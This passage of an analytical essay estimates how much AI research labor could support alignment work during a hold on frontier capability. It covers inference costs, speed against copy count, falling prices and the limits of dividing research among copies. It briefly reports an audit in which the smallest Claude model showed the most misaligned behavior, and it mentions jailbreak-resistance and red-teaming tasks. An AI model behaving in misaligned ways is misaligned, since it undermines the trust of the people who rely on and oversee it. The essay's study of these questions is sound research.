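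Actual spending gives a rough check. OpenAI (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and its researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's prices as $8 per million tokens of input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. At those prices, the median agent request would cost about 7 cents, and 100 million new tokens about $1,400. The median researcher's $600 would buy 0.4 workdays of AI labor a day if k is 100 million, and about four if it is 10 million. The spending figures can't show which value of k is right, because they don't measure how much human work the tokens replaced. OpenAI also counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organization, but that measures how long agents run, not how much they get done.

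### More copies or faster copies

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. A developer can make a copy faster by spreading the model over several chips, so that each one fetches only part of the weights. The chips then have to exchange partial results several times in each layer of the model, and the delay grows with the number of chips. Erdil's simple version of this, with the batch at its best size, is:

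time per token = 2·n·t·(√G − 1) + p·N / (G·B)

G is the number of chips, n the number of exchanges per token and t the delay for one hop between chips. With 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond per hop, the 70-billion-weight model runs fastest on about 16 chips, at roughly 310 tokens a second. That is more than six times its speed on one chip, so each of the 16 chips produces about 40 percent of what it would produce alone. Adding more chips would slow the model down. Erdil includes more sources of delay in his full calculation and estimates a top speed closer to 150 tokens a second for a similar model on H100s.

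Real systems lose much more total output as the speed of each copy rises. In a configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the throughput of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Speed rose about tenfold, total output fell about thirtyfold, and the number of copies running at once fell about three-hundredfold. If the same tradeoff applied to the running example, each copy would write ten times as fast, but the supply would drop from 173,000 workdays a day to about 5,800.

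Speculative decoding improves the trade-off between speed and cost per token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping the draft up to the first token it rejects. The rule for rejecting and replacing tokens gives the output exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil calculates that this roughly doubles the speed of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at a slightly higher cost per token. The small model is useful during a hold because it makes copies faster without changing what they can do.

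Specialized hardware can be faster still. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and more than 6,000 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Speed doesn't rise in proportion to bandwidth, though. Groq's chips have about 24 times the H100's bandwidth, but in the 2024 data that Erdil used they were only two to three times as fast as the fastest NVIDIA-based service, because delays between steps matter more. TileRT, a program for ordinary GPUs, reduces those delays by keeping the entire model running as one continuous process. SemiAnalysis measured it at 340 tokens a second on eight B200s, compared with a previous best of 181, but the eight chips could serve only one copy at a time.

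Customers can already buy extra speed. Fable 5.2's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the normal price, or $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. The premium was higher in February, when Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode on Claude Opus 4.6, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Claude*. OpenAI also offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed for its GPT-5.6 Sol model (*Fast mode for API Customers*). Companies chose these prices, so they are only a loose guide to how many more chips the extra speed requires.

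Faster writing speeds up an agent's work by a smaller factor, because the agent also waits for its tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* has a median output of about 150 tokens per request and adds a median delay of about one second for each tool call. A step with those values takes six seconds at 30 tokens a second and one and a half seconds at 300, so writing ten times as fast makes the agent four times as fast. Faster writing hardly helps when the tool is an experiment that runs overnight. It helps most with long chains of reasoning, where each step depends on the one before and extra copies can't speed up the work.

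Kokotajlo hopes for a billion AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed. By Epoch AI's conversion, a person thinks at about 8 tokens a second, so each AI would need about 830 tokens a second, well above what TileRT reached. At the example's 2,000 tokens a second per chip, a billion AIs would need more than 400 million accelerators, even if running each one that fast didn't reduce a chip's total throughput. The plan is for the 2030s, and chips are improving quickly at this kind of work. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on its Vera Rubin system as on the GB300, at 160 tokens a second per user.

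### Moving chips from training to inference

A hold on frontier capability frees chips that developers would otherwise use to train stronger models. GPUs can switch from training to inference with a change of software, though older ones may serve agents poorly, as the H200 does. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s and used about 44 percent of it for inference. That left the equivalent of about 620,000 H100s for training and experiments. Epoch AI's figures imply a rate of about 460 tokens a second per H100. At that rate, and with k at 100 million tokens per workday, running AI researchers on all of this freed capacity would supply about 245,000 workdays of labor a day.

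Paying customers would compete for these chips. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with invented shares of a company's computing power before and after pacing. Capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Customers take 32 of the 46 percentage points that pacing frees. On a stock of chips the size of OpenAI's in 2025, the other 14 points would supply about 61,000 workdays a day if none of that computing power went to experiments or safeguards.

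Companies have a strong reason to favor customers when allocating chips. In the running example, a workday of AI labor costs about $32 in chips, while the same number of tokens would sell for about $1,400 at Fable 5.2's list prices. Fable 5.2 may need much more chip time per token than the example assumes, but the gap is so wide that a company probably loses far more in sales than it spends on running costs for each chip it assigns to alignment research. It would lose less when few customers are using the chips, and research agents can wait for those times.

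The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, or to donate the 25 percent to safety nonprofits. On the same stock of chips, 25 percent could supply about 109,000 workdays a day, minus whatever the experiments need. The group would start with a safety minimum of around 5 percent, or about 22,000 workdays a day, and raise it if the research didn't also advance capabilities too much.

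The group's simplest option for an immediate pause would require companies to use their computing power only for outside customers and leave the rest idle. That would be easy to enforce, but the companies' own alignment researchers would have no AI labor unless the rule exempted them.

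## Falling inference cost at a fixed capability level

These estimates use today's chips and models. Over a hold of several years, the same capability would probably become cheaper to run, so the same budget would pay for more copies. Prices have fallen very fast in recent years, but much of the drop came with newly trained models, which some kinds of hold would forbid.

### The price of a fixed score

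To track the price of a capability level, a researcher picks a benchmark and a target score and finds the models that reach it. Each model's cost per question is the number of tokens it used per question times its price per token on a given date. The lowest of these costs is the price of reaching the score on that date, and the researcher repeats the calculation for later dates.

For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye tracked the price of a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and they report the results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 with OpenAI's o3-mini. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question,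 a 725-fold drop. Over all five benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). It fell more slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates this trend from 2023.

The rate also depends on how recently any model first reached the score. The price falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If the quarterly rate slowed evenly between those two points, a newly reached score would become about 350 times cheaper in its first two years, roughly twice the drop from a steady 13-fold a year. After that, the price would fall more slowly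 than the average, which matters for a plan like AI 2040, where a hold can last indefinitely.

The decline can look even faster when comparing individual models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Astra had come out only about two months earlier, and at that rate costs would fall about 90,000-fold in a year. But Astra was an expensive starting point. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed its price per token at 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 percent of Fable's cost per task.

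### Why the estimates differ

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline, of roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted this equation to the models that offered the best score for their cost:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is time in years, and the logit stretches scores near 0 and 100 percent. β₂ is the yearly change in the log price at a fixed score. The price of a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on a software benchmark. The software estimate rests on 13 data points, and its 90 percent confidence interval includes a rise in price. On GPQA Diamond, the price of high scores fell 31-fold a year and that of low scores 1.7-fold, which fits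 Epoch AI's finding that prices fall fastest for newly reached performance levels.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline than Epoch AI does. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks, and estimates that the average price per token at a given capability fell by about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable statistical choices give 1.4- to 2.4-fold. Part of the gap arises because Zhu averages over the whole market while Epoch AI follows the cheapest model. That can't be the main reason, because even the cheapest price among models above the 75th percentile of January 2025 capability fell only about 2.3-fold a year.

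Two other differences probably matter more. First, Zhu's main index uses prices per token, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens for the same task. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Second, the tests differ in breadth. The cheapest of hundreds of models to reach 75 percent on GPQA Diamond is likely to do unusually well on that test and may be worse at other things. A broad scale partly corrects for this. Alignment research needs broad ability, so 13-fold a year is probably too high a rate for research labor.

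Training aimed at benchmarks makes the problem worse. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Six behaved differently for newer models, which could mean that test questions had leaked into training data. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but under one treatment of measurement error it cut the estimated price decline from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold a year. A price index depends on the gaps between models' scores, which, as with the ECI, are less certain than the ranking.

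The same issue came up in a dispute over catch-up algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing model. Estimates from pretraining alone were about 3-fold a year, while an analysis of scores on a broad index gave 16- to 60-fold. A critic of the higher figure objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift compute from training to inference. The fitted rates also ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold across score levels. But the critic agreed that 3-fold was too low, because it leaves out post-training and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). Both sides came to expect that in September 2026 a developer could match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 with about a thirteenth of the training compute.

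One reader of Roodman and Bye's article also pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for some of the price cuts. Another expected the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score, because such work also needs retries, verification and a person's approval. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives some support to the worry that benchmark scores are a poor guide to finished work. It reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee.

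### Chips, serving and new models

Even a correct figure for the overall decline would not apply while frontier capability is held fixed, because the decline has several causes. Chips get cheaper, developers learn to serve the same weights more efficiently, and they train new models, often smaller ones, that match older models' scores. Companies may also accept lower profits, which lowers prices for customers but doesn't let a chip run more copies.

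The contribution of hardware is the easiest to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues use a 30 percent annual fall in the cost of a given amount of chip performance, which means performance per dollar rises about 1.4-fold a year. A longer comparison by Epoch AI gives a similar rate of roughly 1.5-fold a year, with NVIDIA's GB300 delivering about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. Chips may be improving faster than this at running agents. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer gets these gains only by buying new chips, so they don't increase the output of a fixed stock of chips.

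Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to isolate the part of the price decline due to better algorithms. Any company can serve these models, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. The price of reaching a given score with them fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics problems. Dividing by 1.4 to account for hardware leaves a little over 3-fold, with a 90 percent interval on GPQA Diamond from 1.5 to 6.8. Prices across all models fell faster than open-weight prices, by a factor of about 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mathematics problems. Shrinking profit margins could explain the difference.

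The 3-fold figure combines the effects of better serving and new models, which are hard to separate. The prices of unchanged models are a poor guide to how much cheaper those models became to run. Zhu found that these prices fell by only about 7 percent a year, much less than the decline in chip costs alone, so companies evidently don't pass all their savings on to customers of existing models.

Limits on the individual techniques are more informative. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so a chip has less to fetch from memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the weights to a quarter of their size, at some risk of making the model worse, but a developer can't keep repeating the step. Better batching and scheduling can raise output at most tenfold on chips that now run at a tenth of their ideal speed. In the earlier example of an agent's full day, better caching cut the new tokens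 more than fourfold, but even a perfect cache would leave the 1.5 million tokens that the agent writes. Speculative decoding makes each copy faster, but in Erdil's calculation it slightly raises the cost per token. These limits suggest that serving the same weights could get several times cheaper, perhaps quickly if AI workers do the engineering, and that progress would then slow.

New models account for all of the fall in Zhu's capability-adjusted index. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data and existing models' prices hardly moved. This breakdown probably exaggerates the effect of training, because a company that has saved money on chips and serving may wait for a new model before it lowers its prices. Still, other evidence suggests that small models catch up fast. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run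 on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

| Cause of the fall in price | Estimated size | If the hold freezes weights | If the hold freezes the capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | About 1.4-fold a year | Continues if developers may buy new chips | Continues if developers may buy new chips |
| Better serving of the same weights | An unknown part of about 3-fold a year | Continues | Continues |
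| New models that match older ones | The rest of the 3-fold | Stops | Continues |
| Lower profit margins | About 1.2- to 2.5-fold a year | Adds no copies | Adds no copies |

### Smaller models during a hold

Freezing the weights would stop developers from replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one. A strict checksum rule would also forbid quantization, which changes the numbers in the weight file. Inspectors could allow it by quantizing the approved weights the same way themselves and checking that the result matches the developer's file.

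If the hold froze only the capability level, developers could keep training cheaper models, as long as none exceeded the limit. Distillation would be an obvious method, and it looks fairly safe because a student model trained only to copy a teacher at the limit would usually end up somewhat weaker than the teacher.

However, the skills used to shrink models can also help produce stronger ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines *algorithmic efficiency* in terms of the compute needed to train or run a model at a given level of performance. A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to make a cheaper model or a stronger one. Suppose a new method reaches the held level with a tenth of the former training compute. With the full amount, it should do about as well as the old method would have done with ten times as much, which would probably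 put the model over the limit. This makes Larsen and colleagues' worry about companies saving up unused training methods especially serious here, because the companies would be testing and refining those methods throughout the hold.

Making models cheaper to run also makes further training cheaper. Reinforcement learning requires a huge number of attempts at tasks, so its cost is likely to rise and fall with the cost of running models, as Gundlach and colleagues note. This holds even if weights are frozen and the savings come only from better serving, although the freeze would forbid the training itself.

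Small models might also be worse at alignment research than their scores would lead developers to expect. In Kaplan's audit of four Claude models, the smallest showed the most misaligned behavior. Developers would have to test every new model before trusting it with research, so if a hold allowed new small models, they would have to spend some of the savings on testing.

### Two years at different rates

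At 13-fold a year, costs would fall 169-fold in two years. At an illustrative 3-fold a year, they would fall 9-fold. Applied to the earlier example of 100,000 chips and 100 million tokens per workday, as though every gain came from getting more work out of the same chips, the two rates give:

| Fall in cost | Workdays supplied per day after two years | Chip cost per workday |
|---|---|---|
| None | 173,000 | $32 |
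| 3-fold a year | 1.6 million | $3.60 |
| 13-fold a year | 29 million | $0.19 |

At 3-fold a year, it would take about four years and eight months to reach the 169-fold gain.

Even 3-fold a year may be too optimistic if the weights are frozen. Suppose better serving and new models contribute equally to Gundlach and colleagues' 3-fold estimate, each by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Two years of better serving on a fixed stock of chips would then triple the supply of labor, to about 520,000 workdays a day. If developers could also spend the same budget on newer chips, the supply would grow about sixfold. The 13-fold rate is too high even if new models are allowed at the same capability level, because it includes falling profit margins and the premium on newly reached scores.

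How much the difference between 9-fold and 169-fold matters depends on how capable the AIs are when the hold begins. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this by separating the share of research tasks that AIs can do (capability) from how much they get done per unit of compute (efficiency). Tadepalli puts growth in efficiency at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. That includes doing the same tasks better, which a hold might not allow. However much efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do set a ceiling on research capacity:

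R_max = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks AIs can do. σ measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less work on others, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. Suppose that AI labor at the start of the hold is equivalent to ten times the human researchers. Tadepalli's equations then give these research capacities, as multiples of what the humans could do alone:

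| Share of tasks AIs can do | At the start | After a 9-fold gain | After a 169-fold gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90 percent | 11 | 64 | 240 | 370 |

If AIs can do half the tasks, a 169-fold gain gives about 7 percent more research capacity than a 9-fold gain. If they can do 90 percent, the larger gain gives nearly four times as much capacity as the smaller one. Cheaper inference therefore adds far more research capacity in a late hold than in an early one. Actual progress would rise by less than research capacity, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

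## Which alignment research can be split among many copies

In the earlier example of a ten-person project, steps the team could not share removed most of the benefit of extra labor, and duplicated work removed some of the rest. Copies can also produce results when nobody can tell whether they are correct. Each of these limits has a simple formula, and together they help show which alignment research divides well.

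### Steps that stay at the old pace

In the 1960s, some computer designers wanted to build faster machines by joining many processors together. Gene Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), objected that about 40 percent of the instructions in real programs were housekeeping that apparently had to run in order. Even if programmers halved that share, he estimated, extra processors could make a program at most five to seven times as fast. The general rule now bears his name:

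speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the work that n workers can divide among themselves, and the rest takes as long as it would with one worker. If workers can divide 90 percent of a project, 100 of them finish it about 9 times as fast as one would, and a million finish it just under 10 times as fast. *Parallel Performance Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Systems*, works out the 99 percent case, where even a million processors can't give more than a 100-fold speedup.

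Amdahl's law describes one project of fixed size. A developer with a million copies could also run thousands of projects in parallel, which would complete many more projects without finishing any of them sooner. The gain would be large if alignment consists of many separate problems, but small if it is a single long project whose parts depend on one another.

### The duplication penalty

Even work that divides well suffers when two researchers make the same discovery. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, built this into a model of economic growth, which in simplified form is:

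rate of progress = δ · R^λ · A^φ

R is the amount spent on research, A is the stock of existing ideas, φ measures how much that stock helps or hinders new research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, extra research brings extra duplication, which the two economists call "stepping on toes." Forecasters have since borrowed the term for AI research, for instance in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. If nothing else changes, m times the labor gives m^λ times the progress:

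| λ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 126 |

Jones and Williams derive a lower bound for λ from the measured return on research spending. They multiply a cautious return of 30 percent by research's share of output (2.2 percent) and divide by annual productivity growth (1.25 percent), which gives about 0.5. They also mention an estimate of 0.2, but doubt it because it relies on patent data. The discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a post by Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, gives 0.4 as about the harshest penalty in use. At that value, having 50 times as many workers increases speed about fivefold.

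These numbers may not carry over to AI copies. Some of the duplication in Jones and Williams' model comes from companies racing for the same patent, and copies that work for one developer have no reason to race. A company that hires a thousand more people has to accept weaker candidates, whereas the thousandth copy is as good as the first. But copies of one model think alike, and a commenter on the *Slow corporations* post worries that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times.

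A single exponent also fits badly over a very wide range of team sizes. With λ at 0.4, a thousand researchers would accomplish only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Going from 100 researchers to 1,000 would make the work go 2.5 times as fast, which is more plausible.

At the other end of the range, the formula has no ceiling. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test the improvements over several rounds. Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing their work and combining the results,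 such as software for coordinating teams of agents.

He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same context and share code and experiment logs. That would raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Further increases would require better coordination software. This software is a kind of scaffold, so a hold on whole-system performance could restrict it.

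### Many attempts at one problem

Copies can also all try the same problem independently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance. This is the most hopeful of the three formulas, because a model that almost always fails on a single attempt will usually succeed at least once if it gets enough attempts. The formula assumes that the attempts fail independently and that someone can recognize a success.

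Copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose the 1 percent success rate is an average, and the copies succeed one time in ten on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve about 10 percent of all problems instead of 63 percent, because they would solve nearly all of the first group and none of the others. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Two attempts at each problem still solve only half, but the formula with the average success rate predicts three quarters.

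An unreliable checker is just as damaging. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calculates the final success rate by multiplying the chance that the checker accepts anything by the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose p is again 1 percent, and the checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Wrong answers are so common that only about 15 percent of the accepted answers are correct. The success rate after a hundred attempts is therefore about 15 percent, and further attempts hardly raise it. If the checker accepts only 0.1 percent of wrong answers, the success rate after a hundred attempts is 57 percent.

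Experiments have found this plateau. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), models had up to 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem and produced at least one correct answer for more than 95 percent of the problems. But common ways of choosing an answer, such as taking a majority vote or having another model score the answers, stopped improving before 100 attempts. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern, and its blinded audit found that only a small fraction of the correct answers selected had a defensible derivation. That is a bad sign for alignment research, where people need the reasoning to judge whether a result will still hold for more capable models.

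Leike's early proposal relied on people picking the best from as many as a million AI-generated ideas. If one idea in a million is a breakthrough and reviewers wrongly accept one bad idea in a thousand, they will accept about a thousand bad ideas along with the good one.

### How alignment tasks divide

Nate Soares offers a rule of thumb in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Alignment work divides better the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, and worse the more it depends on having the right concepts. His clearest example of divisible work is a large army of people studying an artificial mind with good transparency tools. The formulas suggest the following sorting:

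| Research task | How copies can divide it | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) | Each copy attacks separately | Copies find the same weaknesses |
| Building evaluations | Each copy writes tests for a different behavior | Somebody must judge whether a test measures what it should |
| Replicating published experiments | One result per copy | Chips for experiments |
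| Hyperparameter search (trying out training settings) | One group of settings per copy | Chips for experiments |
| Interpretability labelling (describing what parts of a network respond to) | One part per copy | Labels that sound right and aren't |
| Long chains of experiments | Only within each step | Waiting for each result before designing the next experiment |
| Theory | Copies can try rival approaches, but each argument is a chain | Informal arguments are hard to check |
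| Forming new concepts | Copies can propose many | Few people can recognize a good concept early, and testing one may take years |

Red teaming is the alignment research best suited to repeated attempts, because failed attacks use only computing power and a successful one is usually easy to recognize. Replication and hyperparameter search can in principle be split almost as well, but every copy needs chips to run its experiments, and chips are scarce.

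A task's place in the table can change. A commenter on Soares's post points out that interpretability also involves serial work, such as figuring out how to interpret this type of network in the first place. Copies can label a million parts of a network only after somebody finds a way to divide it into meaningful parts. Much alignment work probably follows this pattern, with a slow stage that defines the task and a fast stage that carries it out.

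### Soares's argument for serial time

Soares thinks the slow stage determines the outcome. He supposes that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If the AI is 26 years away, any work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if that work also completes all 900 parallel person-years. Soares was arguing against researchers who justify capabilities work by its benefits to alignment, but the same numbers apply to a hold on capability. AI copies could finish the 900 person-years almost at once, but the project would still take 25 years.

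The numbers are invented, and Soares says his real view is more complicated. He expects long serial stretches because, in his reading of history, a field sometimes has to train a new generation on a half-finished framework before anyone both knows the tools well and is young enough to see past the framework's mistakes.

This account of progress suggests a problem with a hold that freezes weights. All the copies have the same training, and developers can't train a new model on what the field has learned since. The copies can read new papers, but it is an open question whether reading is enough for them to abandon a framework they absorbed in training.

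One reader of the post objected that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, and that engineering is much easier to divide, as the speed of technical progress in wartime suggests. The response was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that a large engineering workforce will become useful only after somebody has found out.

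Another reader accepted the argument if success requires a comprehensive theory. If a less rigorous craft is enough to align AIs of about human ability, people can use those AIs to extend the craft to the next generation of AIs, which is essentially Leike's plan. This disagreement affects the value of a hold more than the exact size of the duplication penalty does. By Soares's numbers, even perfect division of labor leaves 25 years of work, but a craft built from many experiments and tests could advance quickly with many copies.

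### Faster copies

Soares's argument assumes that researchers think at human speed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a Redwood Research post about an Anthropic model, Greenblatt distinguishes speeding up researchers from adding more of them. A serial labor acceleration of 4 means that AI is as useful to a company as having its entire staff do everything four times as fast without AI. A parallel labor acceleration of 4 means that AI is as useful as having four times the staff, with the same mix of skills. Greenblatt considers parallel acceleration much less useful than serial acceleration by the same factor.

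A faster researcher also gets through the serial steps faster. Amdahl likewise argued that parallel computer hardware is wasted unless sequential speed rises nearly as much. If a step consists entirely of thinking, a copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person finishes it in a tenth of the time, so Soares's 25 years would become two and a half.

This can justify giving up a great deal of total output. By Amdahl's law, a project that is 90 percent divisible finishes about 10 times as fast with 100,000 copies as with one. In the configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, making each copy about ten times as fast reduced the number of copies about three-hundredfold. The same chips would then run about 330 fast copies, with a thirtieth of the total output, but the project would finish about 97 times as fast as with one ordinary copy. A project that is almost perfectly divisible would finish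 sooner with the larger number of slower copies.

If 5 of Soares's 25 years went to waiting for experiments, however, copies thinking ten times as fast would need seven years, and copies thinking a hundred times as fast would still need more than five. In theory, extra copies could shorten the wait by running the next experiment for every possible result in advance. If each experiment has ten possible outcomes that determine the next one, a million parallel runs cover six steps of the chain. Each further step takes ten times as many runs, so this method uses a great deal of compute to save a little time. Thinking faster also doesn't correct an AI's poor judgment about which experiments to run.

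### Small teams of agents

Most measurements of agent teams cover a handful of agents on tasks that a program can score. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, tested whether coordination helps four agents write faster GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. The researchers compared three arrangements: agents working independently, agents sharing findings, and agents sharing findings with specialized research roles. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, on four tasks each. Luna failed one task under every arrangement, which left seven comparisons.

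Sharing plus roles did best in all seven cases, producing kernels that took 2 to 28 percent less time to run than those from independent agents. Sharing alone helped in five cases and hurt in two. On one task, Luna's best kernel took 11.9 milliseconds when the agents worked independently, 15.6 when they shared findings, and 10.5 when they also had roles. Where sharing alone hurt, it probably drew all the agents toward the same mediocre idea, though Zhou and colleagues did not measure how varied the agents' approaches were. They also report no repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Since every team had four agents, the results don't show how the gain changes with more agents.

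The study also compared the full system with a single-agent baseline on AI research tasks, including one on making a model resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training). The full system raised the jailbreak score from 11.3 to 35.5 with Luna, but only from 81.1 to 81.3 with Astra. Each agent in a team had as much time as the baseline agent, so the teams used more computing power. The near-zero gain for Astra fits a remark in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on groups of agents, that coordination helps less as the single agent gets stronger. But this pattern didn't hold on kernels, where Astra's teams gained at least as much as Luna's.

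Parallel agents can duplicate each other's work even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while working on a software library. Two of them made the same change about two minutes apart and got the same score, because neither could see the other's attempt when it started. One then posted a note claiming its next direction, but another agent duplicated that work too. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks, with a 21 percent gain on a programming contest problem. They did no better than one on the task closest to AI research, improving the training of a small chat model.

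Performance keeps improving as teams grow, but more slowly. *Avalon-M1* cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, in which scores rose with diminishing returns as teams grew from one agent to a hundred. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents times the logarithm of the running time. Under this formula, going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps no more than going from 10 to 100. The fit is only weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the researchers chose a formula that assumes them before fitting it.

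### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest known team of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can, 88 hours after the first agents started. That is about 100 agent-years of work, which is an estimate because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens, equivalent to more than 2,000 working years of human thought at Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens a workday.

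This counts against a strong reading of Soares's argument. Mathematics is one of his main examples of serial work, and the question had been open for about 90 years. The agents presumably still had to build long arguments step by step, but they got through the steps in days.

The Navier–Stokes effort is much weaker evidence that the number of agents was decisive. *Avalon-M1* notes that nobody tried the problem with a single agent. About 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so the larger effort began with a serial step already done. People chose which version of the problem each group would attack and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to pass the best insights between groups. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model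 during the effort, so capability was not held fixed as labor increased.

The problem also suited a large team unusually well. Its official statement dates from 2000, and rumors that others had solved Millennium Prize problems had encouraged OpenAI to try. After the agents found a proof, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. When a checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, the number of failed attempts hardly matters.

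Few alignment problems come with such a checker. As one participant in the discussion of Soares's post pointed out, deductive proof can't settle whether a system is aligned. Proofs could still help with narrower questions, such as whether a monitoring method works under stated assumptions, and a large team might make very fast progress on those. Lean can't check whether the assumptions fit real models, so someone would first have to choose them and judge the fit.

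## How experiment compute limits the gain from extra labor

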